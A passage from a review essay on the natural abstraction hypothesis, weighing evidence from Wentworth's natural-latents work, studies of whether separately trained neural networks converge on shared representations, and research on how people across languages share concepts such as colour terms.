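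However, these studies compress a model's parameters, while abstractability is about a system's state, which may not be compressible even when the parameters are. For example, the diffusion constant describes how fast ink spreads, but predicting where the ink will be in a minute also requires knowing where it is now, which could take many numbers.

Sloppiness also makes it harder to infer what is inside a model from how well it predicts. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) warns that the property that makes sloppy models predict reliably can also make a good fit weaker evidence about the underlying mechanism. Two models can match on the stiff parameter combinations and differ in almost everything else. The evidence therefore supports the useful abstraction hypothesis, which Maxwell accepted, better than the unique abstraction hypothesis, which he rejected.

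### Choosing the parts and the cut-off

In slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth wrote that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". This is a weaker claim than saying that most systems have small summaries. An experimenter who can choose the chunks and the minimum distance between them can keep adjusting both until the summary is small. In the random network, for example, the method failed mainly when the regions overlapped or were very close. Excluding those cases is reasonable, but a fair test would fix the minimum distance in advance and report how the summary's dimension changes with distance.

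The number of dimensions also depends on how much error one accepts. For the gravitational pull of the same cluster, it can be three, eight or about 120. A cut-off at the edge of a step in the staircase is much less arbitrary than one on a smooth slope, but other systems may have no steps.

In the random network, the choice of units also affects the sizes of the singular values, though not how many are above zero. Measuring one variable in millimetres instead of metres makes its covariances with other variables a thousand times larger. Anyone who discards small singular values should therefore rescale the variables first, so that the sizes reflect how much information the regions share.

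It is also unclear what counts as "low". Living things copy DNA very accurately, so a lot of detail survives over long periods. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. That is tiny compared with a complete description of the roughly 100 trillion atoms in a human cell, so it satisfies abstractability as Wentworth stated it. But it is far more information than the three numbers that describe a gas. A claim that covers both cases places little limit on how complicated an abstraction can be.

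Social systems may be even harder to summarize. One early reader called the social sciences a notable exception to the pattern of small summaries, and thought human values were more like what those sciences study than like physics. Writing and computers carry details over great distances with little loss, and a single wrong digit in an account number can send a payment to another country. But an insurer can predict next year's claims quite well without knowing much about any particular driver. Whether a small summary of a society is enough probably depends on what one wants to predict, so societies are a poor fit for a hypothesis about summaries that serve almost every purpose.

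Our impression of how well the world compresses may also be biased. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan 2025 Update* gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Chemists can get this number from a detailed simulation, but no diagram explains why it isn't −96°C, because too many interactions contribute. Textbooks leave out such explanations and keep the simple ones, which is a good reason not to treat their examples as a random sample. Methanol isn't quite a counterexample to abstractability, though, because its freezing point is a single number that summarizes all those interactions, however hard it is to derive.

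### The abstraction thermometer

Wentworth's proposed thermometer for abstractions would leave the experimenter much less choice. In September 2021 he felt very close to a first version, a program that could measure the abstractions in a detailed simulation. The design assumed that the probability distributions involved would have a particular simple form. By 2023 he had concluded that his proof of this was wrong, and *Natural Abstractions* reports that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

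He and Lorell tried to use natural latents in practice in late 2023 and early 2024. They spent three or four months on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because it had taught them so little. They had deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, so the failure is weak evidence against the theory. They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, which produced nothing notable. Success there would have been an especially good test, because a simulator built on the right summaries should be measurably faster than existing ones at the same accuracy.

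By the end of 2025, natural latents were no longer the pair's main focus. *The Plan 2025 Update* describes two ways forward. One is to keep looking for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries stand out, as chaos does for the energy of a gas. The other is to train different networks on data from the physical world and work backwards from whatever they all represent.

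## Do separately trained networks form the same abstractions?

Wentworth's idea of working backwards from what different networks all represent will succeed only if their representations have something in common. Machine-learning researchers have gathered plenty of data on this, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can compare two networks number by number. One network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the fifth number in one has no connection with the fifth in the other.

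### Ways to compare two networks

Most researchers compare how each network relates its inputs to one another. The numbers a network produces for an input are the coordinates of a point. A network might place a photograph of a dog near one of a wolf and far from one of a teapot, and researchers can then check whether another network does the same.

The simplest measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, they find the ten other photographs closest to it in a vision network's representation. They then find the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model's representation. If three of those captions belong to any of those ten photographs, the overlap for this pair is 0.3. The score for the two networks is the average overlap over all the pairs.

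Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the distances, not just the shortest. For each network, researchers make a table of how similar every input is to every other, measured from the average point. The CKA score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two tables match. Rotating one network's points or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer, train only that layer, and measure how well the hybrid performs. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), Lenc and Vedaldi used this method in 2015 and found that the early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than the later ones. The connecting layer may learn part of the task itself, as a probe can,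 so a hybrid that performs well doesn't show that the two networks organise information alike.

Researchers can also train a function to translate one network's points into the other's and check whether each translated point is closest to the correct target.

### High scores from noise

With only two inputs, any two networks that tell them apart get a perfect CKA score, because each table contains a single distance and the score ignores overall size. Having many dimensions causes a similar problem. Random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two tables made from pure noise match.

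If two networks produce independent random noise in d dimensions for n inputs, their CKA score averages about d/(n + d). The chance level for the overlap of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), whatever the dimension:

| Inputs | Dimensions | CKA from noise | Overlap of ten neighbours from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
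| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Larger models usually have more dimensions, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if they share nothing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified this problem and a second one caused by depth. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of exceeding some high score by luck. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed it is 30% for two networks with 6 layers each (36 pairs) and 99.7% for two with 24 layers each (576 pairs). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the best score more for deeper networks.

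To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the captions so that they are paired with the wrong photographs, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They subtract this threshold from the real score and rescale the result so that a perfect match still scores 1. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

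### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim that networks converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues argued that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways, and that they are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that images and text are different views of the same world, so networks that learn from either should represent it similarly. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

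This goes further than Wentworth's convergence claim, under which learners must share certain summaries but can differ in everything else. The main evidence was that nearest-neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images was higher for more capable language models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures that use all the distances also lost their trends, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

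The calibration weakens the original argument less than it might seem to, because Huh's team relied on nearest neighbours rather than CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the team had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA. The paper also stresses that a similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the networks, which turned out to matter a great deal.

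### The same categories, arranged differently

When there are only 1,024 images to choose from, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two networks can share neighbours simply because the set contains no closer images. Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding images. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 image-text pairs, but only 0.8% with 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the dataset grew.

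For a photograph of a car, for example, the vision model might find another car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two results differ even though both are reasonable.

When Koepke's team counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They concluded that networks trained on images and networks trained on text learn the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

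Missing information could explain this, since a short caption doesn't describe a car's pose. So the team also tried captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below the level between two vision models.

However, when they ranked pairs of images by similarity within a single category, the agreement between vision and language was 77–85% of that between vision models. When they ranked all pairs together, it was only 51–58%. If the networks disagreed mainly about fine detail, we would expect the percentage to be lower within a category than across all pairs.

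These findings count more against the Platonic hypothesis than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth roughly predicts that networks will share a concept of a car but differ in the details. But agreement on broad categories isn't a severe test, because people use those same categories when they choose what to photograph and when they write captions.

Koepke's team also found that the trend with capability was levelling off. Among the 55 language models they tested, the newest matched vision models less well than the older trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between capability and overlap across 21 language models was 0.66, compared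 with 0.46 for the Wikipedia set. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. The researchers found the trend when they measured capability by general knowledge or science questions, but found no significant trend for mathematical reasoning, which has less to do with anything visible.

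In the same study, vision and language models that had never trained together had overlap scores just above 0.3 when given good captions, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models scored about 0.5. CLIP, whose two halves were trained together to match images with captions, scored lower than the separate vision and language models. Its training rewards placing an image close to its own caption, which doesn't require the image and caption to have the same neighbors. So the overlap score isn't a good measure of whether one network can use another's representations.

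The shared part is also low-dimensional. Compressing the representations to about 100 dimensions preserved most of the agreement, even though those of the language models originally had between 1,536 and 5,120. This is some evidence that networks share compact summaries, as abstractability and convergence together would predict. But the result comes from the small Wikipedia collection, where the overlap mainly reflects broad categories, which may not need many dimensions.

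### Neighbours, trees and distances

The two measures Gröger compared differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, to try to separate the effects of these differences. The measure links each network's points into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap also rose with capability and remained significant after calibration for all 204 pairs of models.

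You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. At one setting, a link with a 10% difference earned about two fifths of full credit. Scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. The trend with capability flattened as the requirement became stricter. They concluded that networks agree on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but agree much less on distances.

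The tree is less global than it looks, because it includes every point's link to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models, so the measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with a single neighbour.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration of CKA. The threshold for a pair of models depends mainly on the layers that spread their points over the most dimensions, even if the best real match is between other layers. In some model families this threshold grows with size as fast as the score, so subtracting it can erase a real trend. When they compared layers chosen in advance, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested. Two of these families had only three sizes each, so this is weak evidence of global convergence,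 but it shows that Gröger's result doesn't rule convergence out.

Preparing the data differently can even reverse a trend. Huh's team limited extreme values before comparing networks. When Shi's team did the same for one family of language models, both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap rose with model size, but without this step both fell as size increased. Researchers who claim that larger networks are more alike therefore need to specify the layers, the scale and how they prepared the data, preferably before seeing the scores.

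Distances may be less stable than neighbours because a network can rescale its features without changing its predictions. Suppose a network represents an animal by its size and its furriness, and a final layer adds the two to make a prediction. If we double the number for size and halve its weight in the final layer, every prediction stays the same, but the distances between animals change. Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, distances matched in none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size. With weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, they matched reliably once the runs had 4,096 examples. The training method can therefore make distances differ between two networks that have learned the same thing from their data.

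### Translation without a dictionary

Translation is a more demanding test than a similarity score, especially if the translator never sees matching examples. Someone with two unlabeled maps of the same islands, one of them upside down, could match the islands by shape if the coastlines were irregular, but not if every island were a circle of the same size, spaced evenly.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector (a list of numbers). They trained a translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. It learned to convert both sets of vectors into a common space, and from there into either model's space.

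The translator was trained to meet four requirements. Another network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should be unable to do so. Vectors that go into the common space and back to their own model's space should come out unchanged, as should vectors that go to the other model's space and back. Translation should also preserve how similar the passages are to one another.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a new passage and looked for the closest of 8,192 real vectors from the other model. For models built on different base networks, the closest was the correct one 82–100% of the time. A random guess would be correct about once in 8,192 tries. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts, but luck can't explain accuracies this high.

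This is good evidence for the unique abstraction hypothesis, in Maxwell's sense, for these models. They could have summarized the same text in quite different ways, yet a workable translation still existed. The theorem on natural latents guarantees that a translation exists under certain conditions, but not that it can be found, and here a fairly small network learned one.

The translators did not always succeed. They had learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, and on medical records their accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For translation to and from the text vectors of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. The failures could mean that the spaces really differ in these cases, or only that the translators had learned too little about them.

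Three of the models shared a base network, BERT. Between these models, the right vector was the closest at least 99% of the time even without translation, presumably because they had started from the same trained weights. Counting them as independent learners would greatly exaggerate convergence.

### Individual features

Similarity scores and translations compare whole representations, but the natural abstraction hypothesis is about particular concepts. To look for these, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and represent each pattern of activity in a network as a combination of a few of them. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

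In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoders' starting weights. The autoencoders learned partly different features. Because they all described the same network, this can't be evidence that separately trained networks form different abstractions. It is evidence against the tool, or at least against treating one autoencoder's features as a complete list of the network's concepts. For example, one autoencoder might divide "dog" into puppies and adults, and another into large dogs and small ones, and both could describe the network's activity equally well.

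But the differences between dictionaries may also come partly from the network. If it has a definite set of concepts, a better tool should find the same ones every time. If many dictionaries describe it equally well, there may be no definite set to find, which would be a problem for Wentworth's view that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. Researchers could investigate this by training autoencoders with different seeds on a small network whose features they had built in. If the dictionaries still differed, the tool would be the cause.

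The result also gives a baseline for comparing networks. Suppose two autoencoders share 60% of their features when trained on the same network and 55% when trained on different ones. The two networks would then be almost as similar as this method could show, even though 55% alone looks like weak agreement.

### One picture, two ways to draw it

Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. Some had evolved over many generations as people picked the images they found interesting. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

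The networks produced matching pictures but represented them very differently. The evolved networks tended to represent meaningful parts of the picture separately. The trained networks had what Kumar's team call fractured and entangled representations. They computed a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces and mixed it with unrelated features.

This shows that networks with the same behaviour can have different internal structures. Koepke and colleagues cite it as a warning against inferring shared structure from compatible behaviour. As with Clune's networks, a different selection mechanism led to a different structure, although every network ended up meeting the same criterion.

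This comparison is weaker evidence against convergence in networks with broad abilities. A network that draws one fixed face never has to move the mouth or draw a second face, so nothing in its task rewards it for treating the mouth as a unit. The evolved networks' ancestors had drawn many different pictures, and people had kept those whose variations looked promising. The networks therefore differed in their history of tasks as well as in the search method, and we can't tell which caused the result.

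### When a theorem guarantees a match

Nayebi's result on convergence, mentioned earlier, gives conditions under which two agents must have equivalent memories. Suppose two agents bet only on whether it will rain tomorrow, and a bet counts as clear if one side has at least a 75% chance of winning. After some mornings the chance of rain is 90%, after others 80%, and after the rest 10%. The corollary requires the following:

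- Both agents face the same family of tests, and their regret on it approaches zero. They must then distinguish the 90% mornings from the 10% mornings.
- Neither memory contains superfluous distinctions. Each agent must therefore treat the 90% and 80% mornings alike, since betting on rain is clearly right after both.
- Whenever two histories differ in which bets are clearly right, there is some test, with a real chance of coming up, on which the right bets are clearly opposite.

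Without the last condition, the proof would fail for mornings with a 60% chance of rain. These differ from the 90% mornings because there is no clear bet after them. But an agent that confused the two would rightly bet on rain both times, so its low regret would not reveal the confusion.

If all the conditions hold, the two memories group mornings identically, but they can label the groups in any way. One agent might store its two groups as 0 and 1, and the other as two random strings of a thousand digits. With more groups, the distances between groups in one memory could be unrelated to those in the other, so the two could score no better than chance on CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap. These scores therefore don't test the corollary. A proper test would check whether the two memories group the same histories together.

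Nayebi presents the corollary as a formal complement to the Platonic hypothesis, but vision and language models don't satisfy the corollary's conditions, because they train on different tasks and each keeps a great deal of information that the other lacks. The corollary is more useful as a rival explanation for agreement between networks. If the same tasks are enough to make two agents alike, finding two similar networks doesn't show that the world has only one natural set of concepts.

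### Data, architecture or objective

Separately trained networks might form the same abstractions because the world has natural abstractions, or because the networks share training data, an architecture or an objective. Networks can learn human categories from data that people collected. An architecture can make some patterns easier to represent than others. The objective determines which distinctions a network keeps. In the jet-engine study, for example, training by reward and training by prediction preserved different facts about the same engine.

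Few studies change all of these:

| Source | Networks compared | Data | Architecture | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Pythia language models with different seeds | Same | Same | Same |
| Shi and colleagues | Two simple learners that compare pairs of inputs | Same source | Same | Different |
| Jha and colleagues | Text-embedding models | Different, but all text | Mostly different | Similar |
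| Gröger and colleagues | Vision and language models | Images or text | Transformers throughout | Different |

Pythia models that differ only in their random seed provide a baseline for agreement between networks. Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image's caption. The overlap between these Pythia models hardly changed. Between different vision models it typically fell by more than half, and between vision and language models by about 90%. Agreement on fine detail therefore seems to depend heavily on what the networks share besides the world their data describe.

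The two simple learners isolate the effect of the objective. Shi's team proved that, in an idealised setting, the learners will eventually agree on the order of all the distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs agreed exactly on the order for a set of test inputs, though this took about 17 billion examples. Several of the team's predictions failed in ordinary image networks, so the theory doesn't yet describe realistic training well.

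Pixels and words have little in common, but comparing vision and language models is a weaker test when human language has shaped the vision models' training. Some of Gröger's vision models learned to predict human labels, and others, such as CLIP, learned from captions. DINOv2, which Koepke's team used, learned from images without labels or captions, so it makes a cleaner test.

Scientific models provide a stronger test of convergence because they don't have to learn from human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in architecture, training task and input format. Their representations were significantly aligned, and became more so as the models' performance improved. The convergence claim predicts this kind of result, which shared human writing can't easily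 explain.

The models could still agree because they trained on overlapping collections of molecules and materials, which scientists chose. The study therefore also examines structures unlike those in the training data. Agreement on these would be stronger evidence of shared abstractions, provided the models still distinguished the structures from one another. Networks that responded to every unfamiliar structure in much the same way could look alike without having learned anything about matter.

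## Do people share concepts with each other and with machines?

The human-compatibility claim is that natural abstractions are the concepts people ordinarily use, which assumes that people use the same ones. If two neighbours mean different things by "bird", no machine can match both of them, so the fair standard for a machine is how well people match each other.

### Naming shapes that have no names

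Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, tested whether separate groups would invent the same categories for things they had never seen. They created a sequence of 1,500 abstract shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no natural breaks. In each round of an online game, two players saw the same three shapes. One player knew which shape was the target and typed a label of up to six characters, and the other used it to guess the target. Both earned ten cents if the guess was right. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so players could reuse a label only by treating different shapes as the same kind.

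Some people kept the same partner throughout, while others belonged to a group of up to 50 and changed partners every round. Separate pairs had 6% of their labels in common and divided the sequence in different places, while separate groups of 50 had 50% in common and divided it in similar places.

The researchers' explanation is that a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most of the nearly 5,000 labels occurred to very few. If one person in ten would think of "crab" for a certain shape, the chance that at least two people think of it is 1% in a pair but 97% in a group of 50. In a large group, more than one person will therefore almost always think of a popular label, and it can spread, whereas a pair may settle on any odd label that works.

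The groups converged on the same categories even though the shapes had no natural ones. Popularity alone can therefore produce agreement between large societies, which makes such agreement weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it seems.

In six further trials, the researchers trained 37% of the players in each group of 24 to use the rare label "sumo" where most people would say "crab". Every group adopted "sumo". But the trained players used it for the same stretch of shapes as "crab", so the trials show that a determined minority can change a category's name, but not that it can move the category's boundaries. All the players were also English speakers living in the United States, so the groups were much less independent than societies that have never met.

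### Many versions of "penguin"

People also differ over familiar words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), about 1,800 Americans answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions twice, all about a single animal or politician. The two answers matched in 88% of cases, so people weren't guessing.

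A statistical model then grouped people who answered alike, allowing for some inconsistency in each person's answers. This gave 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. Two people chosen at random had a 14–70% chance of sharing a version of an animal concept, depending on the animal, and a 13–33% chance for a politician. Marti and colleagues also used a method from ecology for estimating the number of unseen species, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population. Participants were mostly unaware of this variation and expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did.

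The researchers also report that agreement between people averaged only 50% and was as low as 33% for some concepts. The number of versions is better evidence, because these figures can't be simple rates of agreement. When a question has two possible answers, two people drawn at random from the same group will agree at least about half the time, however divided the group is.

These differences may not matter much for the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They would presumably still all point to the same animal at the zoo. Questions about similarity also don't specify which kind of similarity counts. Someone who compares a penguin with a finch and a dolphin might think of wings or of swimming, so two people with identical knowledge of penguins could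 give different answers.

The number of versions is also not a test of Wentworth's claim that minds choose from a roughly discrete set of concepts. The statistical model assumes that people fall into groups, so it would return groups even if their concepts varied smoothly.

### The same word in another language

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They represented each word by a vector that reflects the words people use around it, mostly in Wikipedia articles. For each word, they found the 100 most similar words in the same language and checked whether the translations of those words were similar to the word's own translation. For example, "beautiful" and "colourful" have a similarity of 0.55 in English, but their French equivalents have a similarity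 of only 0.22. They measured a word's alignment as the correlation between the similarities in the two languages, averaging the results of starting from each language.

| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, time and close relatives | 0.49–0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

As a baseline, Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, and got an average alignment of 0.53. Many words for numbers and relatives therefore align about as well as they could, while words for some ordinary physical things align badly. They found no significant relationship between how concrete a meaning is and how well it aligns.

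Words for numbers, time and family align better across languages than words for natural things. We might have expected the opposite if the world supplied our concepts, since feathers and branches exist almost everywhere, while people invented weeks and counting in tens. Thompson and colleagues suggest that number and family words align well because each belongs to a tightly structured system with few dimensions. Generation and gender are enough to separate "mother", "son" and "grandmother", and once a society counts in tens, the relationship between five and ten is fixed. Many societies can therefore share a concept with a compact structure even if that concept isn't part of nature.

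However, this method measures how people use words, and speakers of two languages can use equivalent words in different contexts while applying them to the same things. Finnish writers might mention feathers mainly when discussing birds, and Spanish writers when discussing pillows, but both would identify the same objects as feathers. Words with several meanings also cause problems, such as the Hungarian word for "seven", which also means "week". People's ratings of how similar Dutch words were to their English translations had a correlation of only 0.33 with the computed alignment.

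Thompson and colleagues reply that errors in the method would be random, whereas alignment was higher between languages whose speakers had similar cultures. This rules out pure noise, but the pattern could still arise because similar cultures write about feathers in similar contexts.

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) compared 35 languages and reached the opposite conclusion about concrete words. It found that their meanings vary less than those of abstract words, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also found that languages are more alike in how meanings relate within a semantic field than between fields. For example, two languages might relate "dog" to "wolf" in the same way but differ in how they relate "dog" to "loyalty". Both teams used Wikipedia, so their results on concreteness probably differ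 because they chose different words or measured variation differently. Both found that meanings are more alike in societies that are closer together or culturally similar.

### Colour names

For colours, researchers can also calculate what a good set of words would look like. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) combined data for English with a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips.

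A language with one word for all colours is as simple as possible but tells the listener nothing. A language with a separate word for each chip is very precise, but if all the chips come up equally often, each word carries about 8.4 bits. Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed that languages balance the two by minimising

I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

Here M is the colour the speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is the colour in the world. The first term, complexity, is the information the word carries about the intended colour. The second term, accuracy, is the information the word gives the listener about the actual colour. The weight β, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy matters compared with simplicity.

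For each value of β there is a best possible set of colour names, and every language in the survey was close to the best for some value. To test whether any reasonable set of names would do as well, the researchers made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting all its categories around the colour wheel. In 93% of languages, the real version did better than all 39. If the shift made no difference, this would happen in only about 2.5% of languages.

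This is some of the best evidence that human categories are efficient summaries. It supports the useful abstraction hypothesis more than the unique one, because languages with quite different sets of colour words can all be near-optimal. But small changes in β explained much of the difference between languages, so a language seems to have few good options once the balance between simplicity and accuracy is fixed.

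Speakers of one language may also share categories without sharing words. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that speakers of Hadzane, the language of Tanzania's Hadza people, named on average only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile got about eight different names. Yet 74% of the groups of tiles that one speaker gave the same name fell wholly within a single colour category found in languages around the world. No speaker had all of these categories, but together the speakers covered them all. The 74% needs to be compared with a chance baseline, though, because a group of only one or two tiles will often fall within a single category anyway.

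### Bodies, needs and contact

Even perfect agreement among people wouldn't show that their concepts come from the structure of the world. Nearly everyone has similar eyes and hands and needs food and shelter, and most societies have traded, intermarried and translated each other's stories for centuries. If people agree for these reasons, an AI system without a body or a history of contact with humans might have quite different concepts.

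In their colour study, Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the distance between colours in a space that engineers designed to match human vision. Birds can see ultraviolet light, so two petals that look the same to us may look different to a bird, and an efficient set of colour names for birds would differ from ours. The study shows that people efficiently summarise the colours they see, but how they see those colours depends on their eyes.

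Many language models have learned only from text, so they can help test how much concepts depend on having a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words on features such as how emotional a word is, how easily it brings an image to mind and how strongly it relates to touch or movement. The models matched people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on those that do. Concepts such as "rough" or "kick" therefore seem to depend partly on having a body, or at least on data that text doesn't supply.

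An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment? (2023)*, suggests that missing data explains the gap between models and people. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains, which were associated with its training on images, extended to touch. An object's look contains a lot of information about how it feels, so a system may be able to learn part of the same concept through a different sense. This fits the theory of natural latents, which concerns variables that can be recovered from any one part of a system. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

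There is also evidence that people's needs affect their concepts. Thompson and colleagues found that words for food, animals and farming had more similar meanings in languages whose speakers got their food in similar ways. Languages in colder climates are also more likely to have separate words for ice and snow. Contact probably matters too, since word meanings were more similar in neighbouring and related languages. But contact doesn't fully explain the link between culture and word meanings, which remained after Thompson and colleagues controlled for distance and shared history.

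Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in how well pairs of languages aligned. That figure doesn't explain why even languages with little in common align to some extent. Their agreement could come from the world or from human bodies and needs that hardly vary.

### Do values create concepts?

Wentworth thinks that an agent's values only affect which of the abstractions available in its environment it uses. An alien that observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just as if it had never observed the Earth. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it either, but would immediately recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they travelled somewhere snowy.

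One critic of this view argued that people reshape concepts to serve their values. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land to any height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any farmer block a flight path, so the law changed. The critic saw this as the concept of ownership adapting to a new goal, fast travel. Wentworth answered that people are bad at writing definitions, and that the old law had described the concept of ownership poorly, which aeroplanes made apparent.

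This reply is plausible for ownership, but it could also explain away almost any evidence that a concept has changed. To test it, researchers would need to measure the concept separately from its definition. They could ask people who have never heard of the law to judge many cases of trespass, from a neighbour's overhanging branch to a plane at 10,000 metres. If even people with no interest in air travel made judgements that matched the new law, Wentworth's explanation would be more plausible than the critic's.

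Another test is to compare the languages of cold and warm places. If Wentworth is right, some languages may lack separate words for ice and snow, but those that have them should put the boundary between the two in about the same place. If people's needs create concepts, the boundary should vary with how people use ice and snow.

A controlled version of the shape game could test this. Experimenters could remove a stretch of shapes from the middle of the sequence to create a natural gap, then pay players extra for telling apart shapes on either side of some other point. The distance between this point and the gap would vary between groups. If people's values only affect which of the available categories they use, most groups should either put a boundary at the gap or have no boundary in that region. If values create categories, the boundary should shift gradually with the rewarded point.

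The colour data suggest that both views could be partly right. In the optimal systems that Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated, the structure changes abruptly at certain values of β, which resembles a choice between discrete options. But the categories also have soft edges and can emerge gradually. Wentworth could answer that colours are a poor test case for discrete concepts because they form a continuum.

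Even if Wentworth is right about concepts, people's values may not be natural abstractions. In a later discussion, he thought it at least 85% likely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, such as trees and other people. He was less sure about human values, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. A machine might therefore understand everything people value even if there is no single natural answer to how much each thing matters.

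### Picking the odd one out

Researchers often compare people with machines by asking both which of three objects is least like the other two. The researchers don't specify which kind of similarity matters, so the choices reveal which properties each participant relies on.

Suppose the objects are a tomato, a red ball and a banana. A person might pick the ball because the others are food, while a network might pick the banana because the others are red and round. To recover these properties from the choices, researchers describe each object by a list of scores and calculate the similarity s of two objects by multiplying their scores on each property and adding up the results. The probability that objects i and j go together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

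P(i and j together) = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

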